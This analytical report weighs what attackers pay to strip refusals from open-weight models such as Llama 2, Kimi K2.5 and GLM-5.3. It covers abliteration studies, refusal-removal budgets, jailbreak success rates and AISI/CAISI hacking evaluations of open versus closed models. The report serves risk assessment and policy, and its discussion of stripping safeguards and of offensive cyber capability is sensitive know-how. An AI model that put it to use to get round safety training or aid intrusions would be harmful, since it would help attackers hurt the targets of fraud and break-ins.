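Almost everyone who ran these tests knew the field. Two of the three people who stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 70B worked at Palisade Research, which studies how AI could be misused, and university researchers ran most of the other tests. The undergraduates in the GPT-4 study wrote requests, which takes no technical skill.

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 participants, from novices with no background in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours asking an ordinary and a stripped Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic virus. All but one found the stripped model much more helpful. None obtained all the necessary information, though one came very close, and they wasted a good deal of time on facts and references the model had invented. The study shows that novices could use a stripped model, with mixed results, but because participants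 were given the model, it didn't test whether they could have stripped it themselves.

The journalists' ten minutes with Llama 3.3 are the closest thing to a test of whether someone without expert training can strip a model's safeguards, but the article doesn't say who at the newspaper ran the program or whether anybody helped. None of these tests gave such a program to a group of untrained people and counted how many succeeded. Defenders of hosted safeguards say that most people lack the skill to strip a model, and critics say that skill is no longer needed, but nobody has measured this.

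Still, there are good reasons to think the cost is much lower than it was. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, describes a program that strips a model's safeguards after two lines of instructions, in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI safety testing, told NPR that this was once work for a senior employee at a leading laboratory but now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop. He must have meant small models, because large ones need more memory than such a laptop has. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

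The cost of teaching a model or raising its capability is less settled, because no two-line program does either. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents may come to do this work, and calls the expertise needed for tuning a fragile barrier when the industry is trying to automate AI research. Rank and colleagues provide some support. In one of their runs, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a small model to write simple programs, raising its score from zero to 37.3%. It worked for more than nine hours, recovered unaided when a training run timed out, and used $4.62 worth of the vendor's service. The best agent's average score also rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 some months later.

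The agents that did well were closed models running on their vendors' machines, where the vendor can monitor use and refuse requests. The best open-weight agent in the test, GLM 5, averaged 13.9%, less than the untrained models scored with a few examples in the prompt. So in early 2026, an attacker who needed an agent to do the tuning still faced a company's safeguards, although different ones. Attackers will depend less on closed agents as open models improve.

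### What stripping does to quality

A stripped model is useful to an attacker only if it complies and remains competent. Compliance is rarely the problem. Hadley put harmful requests related to terrorism to 27 models, two of which were stripped versions from public sites. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, each asked once. Refusals are hard to count, however, because some answers open with a warning and then supply the content, as 15% of all the responses in his test did. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports a refusal rate across 74 models of 43.3% when counting refusal phrases and 35.0% when an automatic judge read the same answers. Counting phrases alone can therefore overstate how often a stripped model refuses.

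Findings conflict on how stripping affects a model's competence, and much of the conflict comes from the choice of test. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) removed refusals from six open models of 8 to 32 billion weights and tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. No score moved by more than 2.1 points, and four of the six rose slightly. The scores of the 42 stripped models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average. Stripping also made 41 of those models refuse fewer harmless requests, which ordinary users would count as an improvement.

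Stripped models do worse on tests that demand long chains of reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) stripped four reasoning models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard puzzles. All but two of the comparisons showed a loss, typically of 5 to 30% of the original score. The tendency to refuse seems partly linked to abilities that the model uses for other things. Such a loss would hardly affect a chatbot that writes abusive messages, but it might affect a model meant to plan an intrusion over many steps.

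Stripping can also change a model's judgement in ways that a test score misses. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had ordinary and stripped versions of Gemma and Qwen models place bets. The stripped versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words of uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions. Stated confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. The paper is a draft covering two model families, and its betting task has little to do with crime, but it suggests that a stripped model left to act by itself makes more optimistic decisions than the version the developer released.

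In the decision model, the capability lost to stripping lowers q, the quality of the stripped route, only slightly. If test scores reflect usefulness, a stripped copy keeps at least 70% of the original's value on hard reasoning and nearly all of it on easier work. If a stripped model is far worse than the closed model a vendor refused to tune for the attacker, most of that gap existed before the stripping.

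## What it costs to tune and serve the largest open models

The largest open models have ten to forty times as many weights as Llama 3.3, whose refusals the Financial Times removed in under ten minutes. An attacker who wants to use one privately has to rent several expensive processors together, once to remove the refusals and then for every hour he uses the model. For most purposes the running cost is the larger obstacle, and companies that serve many customers on the same machines avoid most of it.

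### Total and active weights

Most very large models are mixtures of experts. The developer divides most of the weights into groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 16 of 896 experts per token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

The total number of weights in such a model determines how much memory it needs, because it may use any expert for the next token. The number of active weights, those it uses for a single token, determines how much computing each token takes. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* gives the example of an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. Loading it takes as much memory as loading any other trillion-weight model, but generating a token takes about as much computing as it would with an ordinary model of 32 billion weights.

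Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion weights in the files of the previous version, GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture. Zhipu gives 744 billion for this family of models, with 40 billion active. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active.

Zhipu publishes GLM-5.3 at one byte per weight, so the model fills roughly 750 GB of memory, too much for any single processor. *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the project that makes vLLM, a widely used free program for running open models, says the model fits on one machine with eight Nvidia H200s. Those have 1,128 GB of memory combined, according to the cloud company Spheron. Users have made a compressed version with half a byte per weight, which Spheron says will run on four H200s or on one machine with eight older H100s. Such compression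 usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 already compressed to about half a byte per weight, and the download is still 1.56 TB. That is slightly too large for a machine with eight Nvidia B200s, which together hold 1,536 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s, the next model up, or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest way to run it. Runpod, which rents out processors, has confirmed that eight B300s are enough.

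Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for its Kimi K3 model. NVIDIA lists production set-ups with 16 to 48, and the cloud company Lambda runs one copy of the model on 16. These numbers suit companies serving many customers, but an attacker working alone needs only enough processors to hold the weights and a single conversation.

### Why a host pays less for each word

A rented machine costs the same whether it answers one person or fifty. GLM-5.3 reads about 40 GB of active weights from memory for each token it writes, which comes to 4 TB per second at 100 tokens (about 75 words) per second. When many requests arrive together, the machine can read a group of weights once and use it for every request that needs it, so each extra request adds little work until the machine is nearly full. A host with steady traffic keeps its machines busy all day, while someone running a copy alone still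 pays for the machine when it sits idle between requests.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates how much more it costs to run a model on rented GPUs than to pay a host per token. Runpod rents an H200 for $3.79 an hour, so eight cost about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. CloudPrice's *GLM 5.3* lists most hosts at $4.40 per million output tokens, so the same output would cost $440, about a nineteenth as much.

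Tom's Hardware suggests that this expense may be the biggest hurdle for attackers, but its calculation is based on one stream of text from a machine that could generate many at once. An attacker who ran nineteen tasks together, with no loss of speed on each, would pay about what the hosts charge. Someone running a team of hacking programs could do that, but not someone asking one question at a time.

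### Removing refusals at this scale

The cost of removing refusals rises less than proportionally with model size. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) reports that researchers removed them from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-weight model, for under $500 of computing. That is more than the dollar or less needed for a small model, but not much more than Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023 on a model with 70 billion weights.

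Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 included altering the model's weights so that it stopped refusing, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, explains that Anthropic's run took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and that Anthropic estimates in a footnote that a team with experience of such work would need 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both prices work out at $2 per GPU-hour, so they cover only machine time, not the researchers' pay. On eight GPUs, the 2,200 GPU-hours would take eleven and a half days and the 600 about three.

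The altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful questions, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The original had refused more than 90%. Anthropic found that the altered model did as well as the original on science questions and only a few per cent worse on some of its hacking tests. The reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* had a larger drop in performance, though Anthropic did not use the same tests.

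Press reports disagree about which model the larger bill, for 2,200 GPU-hours, was for. Tom's Hardware says it was GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, while Vonk and ITmedia say it was GLM-5.3. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model would cost more. Vonk also points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a reason to read Anthropic's warnings with care, but a company that wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to overstate the price.

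An amateur can spend as much and still fail. The anonymous *Kimi-K2.5 Abliteration Research*, a hobbyist's report posted on Hugging Face, describes 13 attempts to remove the model's refusals, using eight rented GPUs for about 55 hours. The model still refused 98% to 100% of a standard set of harmful requests in every attempt but one, which lowered refusals to 67% but garbled the answers. At $2 per GPU-hour, the roughly 440 GPU-hours would have cost $880, more than the researchers who succeeded with the same model had spent.

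The hobbyist concluded that Kimi K2.5's safety training was fundamentally resistant to this kind of alteration, although somebody else had managed it with the previous model, Kimi K2. The researchers did remove K2.5's refusals, so the hobbyist's failure is better explained by his approach than by a lasting defence. Still, it is one of the few records of a competent person without a laboratory trying this on a trillion-weight model. His failure and the gap between Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours and its estimate of 600 for an experienced team both suggest that most of the money at this scale goes on finding out what works.

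An attacker can avoid this bill if someone else publishes the altered weights, as people did with GLM-5.3 within days of its release. Some attackers may not need altered weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, two simple ways of bypassing refusals without changing the weights worked 64% and 92% of the time, and neither worked on Anthropic's own protected models. ITmedia cautions that each figure comes from specific test conditions and doesn't mean that the safeguards fail that often in general. If the results carry over even partly to real use, an attacker could send requests to an ordinary host at $4.40 per million tokens and face only that host's monitoring.

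### A few hours or a standing service

An attacker who wants privacy as well as a compliant model pays rent that depends on which model he runs and for how long. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran Kimi K3 in July 2026 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $2 per processor. At that rate, eight H100s, enough for the compressed GLM-5.3, would cost $16 an hour. Running the full GLM-5.3 on eight H200s costs about $30 an hour at Runpod's price.

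| Model and machine | One hour | 20 hours | 30 days without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, compressed, on eight H100s at $2 | $16 | $320 | $11,520 |
| GLM-5.3 on eight H200s at $3.79 | $30 | $606 | $21,830 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 H100s at $2 | $64 | $1,280 | $46,080 |

Running Kimi K3 on eight B300s would cost less than Hyperstack's price if each B300 rents for under $8 an hour. Kimi K2.5 costs even less to run because it fits on the same machine as GLM-5.3. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the supercomputer centre Discoverer, describes running it on eight H200s.

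The 20-hour column is enough for many kinds of misuse, and some need less time. Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to look for a way to obtain a pandemic virus, and the volunteers spent one to three hours with the model, which would cost $30 to $91 on eight H200s. A fraudster can generate a few thousand letters in an evening and then switch the machine off. Building a single attack on a piece of software can also take only hours. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash turned known browser flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The job cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices for hosted use. Eight hours on a private machine large enough for the full GLM-5.3 would cost $243.

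Other misuses need a model that is always available. A romance-fraud gang has to answer when victims write, and someone selling unrestricted output has to keep the service up for subscribers. A break-in run with AI can also last for weeks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of hacking programs through each stage of a break-in, and argues that much of the criminal economy could gain from running models privately.

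A bill of $21,830 a month would stop a lone stalker but not an established ransomware group. A seller with 1,000 subscribers could cover it by charging each $22 a month. Renting the eight H200s for only eight hours a day would cut the bill to about $7,300 a month, which is still ten times the cost of renting a single processor to run a 70-billion-weight model.

Users also have to pay for hardware while they download the model and deal with technical problems. Downloading Kimi K3 at a gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours, which would cost $222 on Hyperstack's machines. On Hugging Face, a user who plainly knew the software well described trying to run Kimi K3 on H200s. Doubling the number of processors from 16 to 32 barely reduced the memory that each one needed. The remaining memory allowed only conversations too short to be useful, and one recommended setting failed because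 it worked only on newer chips. At $3.79 an hour each, 32 H200s cost $121 an hour, including time spent troubleshooting.

Cloud companies, however, make the work easier because they want customers. Hyperstack, Runpod, Spheron and Lambda have all published instructions for running Kimi K3, and Hyperstack had a working copy eleven minutes after starting the software. An attacker who follows tested instructions on the hardware they specify avoids most of the problems that the user on H200s had, but pays more rent because those instructions call for the expensive machines.

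Some people run these models at home instead. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, got a heavily compressed GLM-5.2 to write 8 tokens a second on a powerful home computer with two graphics cards and 256 GB of memory. That is a page of text a minute, which is enough for somebody who wants answers or threatening letters and can accept the lower quality that compression causes. It is much too slow for long automated jobs. Tom's Hardware estimates that the $20.40 attack used 100 to 300 million tokens, and writing 100 million at 8 a second would take 145 days. The actual wait would be shorter, because most of the tokens in such a job are text that the model reads, which is faster than writing. It would probably still be much longer than eight hours.

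Removing GLM-5.3's refusals and using it for 20 hours costs about $1,800 for an experienced team and about $5,000 for one that needs as much machine time as Anthropic did. The second figure is close to the self-hosting cost in the worked case where a $2,000 safeguard made people give up and sent nobody elsewhere. But once somebody publishes a copy with the refusals removed, the 20 hours cost $606.

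### Hosts that tune very large models

A company that tunes very large open models for customers removes both costs, because it keeps the model loaded and charges each customer for the tokens they use instead of for a whole machine. An attacker could therefore train a trillion-weight model on a few hundred examples and pay only for those examples.

Thinking Machines' hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, opened to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, the same month (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss and Qwen3 among Tinker's other models.

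Tinker's prices favour large models. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) calculates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly for small models, but calls it cheap for large mixtures of experts and for short bursts of work. Training Qwen3-8B, a small model, cost $0.44 per million tokens after a price rise in July 2026. Even if a very large model cost twenty times as much per token, a million-token job would cost less than $9, the price of about 17 minutes on eight H200s. Huynh works for a company that rents out computing and so competes with Tinker, but the argument doesn't depend on his exact multiples.

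An attacker who needs only a small model therefore has no financial reason to use Tinker and would probably go elsewhere whatever checks it made. An attacker who needs a very large model trained on his own material saves a good deal by using Tinker. If he trained GLM-5.3 himself at two bytes per weight, a common precision for training, the weights alone would fill about 1,486 GB, more than one machine with eight H200s can hold. Two such machines cost about $61 an hour. Ten hours of training would cost $606 before counting failed runs, and he would need to know how to spread a training job over 16 GPUs. If Tinker's safeguards shut him out, he would lose those savings and have to manage the training himself.

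Tinker's use of that position is less impressive. When Thinking Machines opened the service to everyone, it stopped vetting users through a waiting list. The remaining safeguards are mostly contractual rules, which don't oblige the company to monitor anyone.

Letting customers download their tuned weights makes it harder for the host to monitor how they use the model, though less so for a huge model than for a small one. A customer can run a tuned 8-billion-weight model on a good home computer, but running a tuned Kimi K2 still means renting eight processors at $30 an hour. Many customers will find it cheaper to keep using the model through Tinker, where the company can see what they do with it. A host that refused downloads of its largest models, or checked the customers who asked for them, would lose little business and could still monitor use. It would have to apply the same checks to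 anyone who asked it to run weights tuned elsewhere, since serving costs an attacker more than tuning.

The choice of models also changes quickly. In late November 2026, the third-party tracking site LLM Reference listed three priced models on Tinker, including Inkling 2 Mini, and dated the newest release to 20 November. That list may be incomplete. But if Tinker now concentrates on Thinking Machines' own Inkling models, how much its safeguards matter will depend on how large those models are and whether anyone else will tune them.

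### Checks on people who rent processors

An attacker turned away by a fine-tuning host has to rent processors elsewhere to work with the largest models. The companies that rent them out sell computing by the hour and let the customer decide what runs on it, so they have much less reason to ask questions. The hobbyist who tried to strip the safeguards from Kimi K2.5 rented machines through Vast.ai, an online marketplace, and the published account of the work mentions no objection from anyone.

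By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that two closed vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic, now require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. As Vonk writes, the bar has dropped "from an access programme for vetted defenders to a rental bill". Anyone who fails to register with OpenAI or Anthropic can now download GLM-5.3, and the company renting them the hardware is the last business that could check their identity.

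In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not made the rule final when President Biden left office in January 2025. That month Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

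Even if it were in force, such a rule would catch few of these people. It would not cover American customers of American companies, or anyone who rented from a company outside the country. The reporting duty covers training a large model, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing. Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours are about 0.13 per cent of the 1.7 million that Meta used to train the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, a small model by the standards of 2026. A provider that had a customer's name would still not know what the customer planned to do, and a criminal who broke into someone else's cloud account would be using the victim's name and money.

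An identity check could still deter people because they would risk getting caught. Unlike protections that developers build into the weights, it would cover every model too large for a home computer, including those already released. It would do nothing about small models. Many honest customers would also have to go through the check, most of whom rent processors for work unrelated to language models.

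### How fast the barrier is falling

The price of a GPU-hour has not fallen much. Gopal and colleagues' estimate for training Llama 2 implies $1.76 to $3.53 per GPU-hour in 2023, and current prices are $2 for an H100 and $3.79 for an H200. Today's GPUs do more work per hour, but the larger savings come from developers fitting the same ability into smaller models. By 2024, a model with 8 billion weights matched an earlier one with 65 billion.

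Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. On 18 August the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 the same score on its general ability index, according to SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.3 needs about half the memory, and Zhipu published its weights around the end of August. Within about five weeks, the hourly rent for an open model with that score fell from $64 on Hyperstack's set-up to $30 on Runpod's, or $16 with the compressed version. This is one pair of models from two rival companies, so it doesn't establish a steady rate of decline, and equal scores on a general index don't make the models equal for any particular misuse.

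Running the best open model has become more expensive. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues tuned Llama 2, which had been the most capable open model, on a single GPU. Running Kimi K3 takes eight of the newest GPUs or 32 H100s, and its files are about 45 times the size of the heavily compressed Llama 2 they used. Developers keep building larger models because larger models do better, and so far each jump in size has put the newest model back out of reach of people with a few hundred dollars.

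Which of the two trends matters depends on the harm. Once a small model can write a convincing phishing message, growth in the largest models doesn't make the fraud any harder. A host that refuses to tune a huge model for a phisher therefore delays him, at most, until a cheaper model is good enough. Attacks on well-defended software are different because defenders can use the newest models to find and fix the same flaws. To keep up, an attacker needs a model close to the best available at the time, and has to pay the rising price of tuning and running it.

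## How close self-hosted models come to the best hosted ones

An attacker who pays to run a very large open model is still limited by what that model can do. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by counting the time from the release of the first closed model that did equally well on their tests to the release of the open one. In 2026, estimates for the best open models ranged from three to seven months. The most detailed tests concern hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

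### Training gpt-oss to do harm

Most of these tests use a model as its developer released it, but an attacker might train it further first. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which lets a model attempt tasks many times and rewards the attempts that succeed. They were imitating an expert attacker who has a similar system, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

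They compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of danger. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on long written answers but did worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1.

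After training on 264 hacking puzzles, gpt-oss scored within the margin of error of the original model on professional-level puzzles, and below o3. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

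An attacker would probably do almost as well without OpenAI's training system. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, both of which cost far less than a million dollars. In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks, and the browser hardly helped. For most attackers, then, the released model with its refusals removed is close to the best they will get, and tests of released models are a fair guide to what these attackers can do.

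The team had few training examples and simple tools, and says it may have missed some of gpt-oss's potential. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily, so a model whose developer did less might have more room to improve. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. The team did not tune the rival open models it used for comparison, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. Like Bengio and colleagues, the team warns that many small increases in risk can add up.

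### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open models trail the best hosted ones at hacking. AISI gave two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

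AISI also tested whether a model could carry out a long attack on its own. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't stay on track through a long task.

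In AISI's unpublished tests of 2025 models, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI does not predict that the gap will keep shrinking. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded, and no open model had yet matched them. AISI's figures may slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

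The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking (a lag of four months) and to GPT-5.2 in overall ability (a lag of six months). The gap varied widely between subjects, as these percentage scores show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
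|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Harder science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

An attacker would hardly notice the gap between self-hosted models and the best hosted ones when asking science questions, but would notice it when trying to break into a browser. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that it keeps private so that developers cannot train on the questions.

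Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, and the two institutes tested it together. On average, it reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the American models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

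An attacker who keeps retrying could achieve more than a model's average score suggests. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once someone has given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

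Retrying is practical for some attacks and risky for others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of their professional-level puzzles. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live network would attract attention. Open models also make each try cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' own prices, one full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

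### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 brought open models much closer to the best closed ones in hacking. Zhipu trained it to find security flaws and claimed at its launch in August that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). But finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and Zhipu's claims about the previous version were too generous.

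Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, Kumari reports, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a private Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so on this test. When Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, in one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

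Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to treat these numbers with care, though a company protecting its sales would not be eager to announce that a free model nearly matches its own on a public test.

In an assessment published in September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's comparison makes the gap look smaller because it uses Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, four months before Zhipu launched GLM-5.3. Zhipu had caught up with the best closed model of the spring, but closed models had improved since. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July gives a rough idea of how much. The best American models took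 full control in about half of their attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview managed a complete exploit in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test. The testers used different set-ups, so the size of that difference is unreliable.

Results since then point to a somewhat wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In late October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another in which a closed model completed all 12. The scenarios differed, but that alone is unlikely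 to explain so large a gap.

Some of GLM-5.3's successes may owe more to memory than skill. In a test of finding flaws in open-source code, Irregular found that the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. ExploitBench uses published flaws too, so memory might have helped both open and closed models there. The previously unknown browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with GLM-5.3 are better evidence of skill, although skilled people were working alongside it.

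### The gap in general ability

For work other than hacking, there are fewer detailed tests and more overall scores. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its general index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

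Epoch's and Raschka's figures are for the best open models, so an attacker with a single graphics card is further behind than they suggest.

### What a blocked customer loses

For an attacker turned away by a closed vendor, the capability gap lowers q, the quality of self-hosting in the decision model. The gap in months is a poor measure of q because q depends on the task. GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, so q is close to 1 there. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of Chrome through any of the flaws tested, so in July q was zero for an attacker who needed to do that. It rose above zero a few weeks later, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3.

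But closed vendors mostly offer older models for tuning, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. CAISI found the open model GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after GPT-4.1. An attacker whom OpenAI refuses to let tune GPT-4.1 can therefore self-host a more capable model if he can pay to run it, though he loses the cheap and convenient hosted service. Safeguards on tuning would withhold much more if a vendor offered to tune its newest model, because an attacker it refused would have to use a model several months behind.

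Even against the newest models, the measured gap between open and hosted models overstates what an attacker gives up by using an open one. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face, while under attack in July, asked closed models for help with its defense, met refusals and turned to a GLM model instead. An ordinary criminal who wants help with hacking may get more from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

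An open-weight model works as well self-hosted as it does on a hosted service, because the weights are the same. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on rented servers and reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two tests. Safeguards on hosted fine-tuning of such a model can therefore make misuse more expensive or troublesome, but they cannot make the attacker's model less capable.

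The exception is the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, when its developer is in the same position as a closed vendor. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launch, and Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. According to @IT's summary, the analyst firm RedMonk finds that these delays are generally growing and that developers' reasons for them are shifting from safety reviews to business. Longer delays would make the safeguards on a developer's own service more useful, but only until the weights are published.

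### When a few months matter

A delay is most useful when defenders can use it, and AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as time for them to prepare. Anthropic used its lead this way by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, before GLM-5.3 appeared.

Finding a flaw early does not protect anyone who is slow to install the fix. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew does. Four months may be plenty for a browser that updates itself but far too little for a hospital's old equipment. Lawfare concludes that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their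 own and companies' systems, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Even if that is right in the long run, a vendor that keeps its newest model from attackers for four months still gives governments and companies time to secure their systems.

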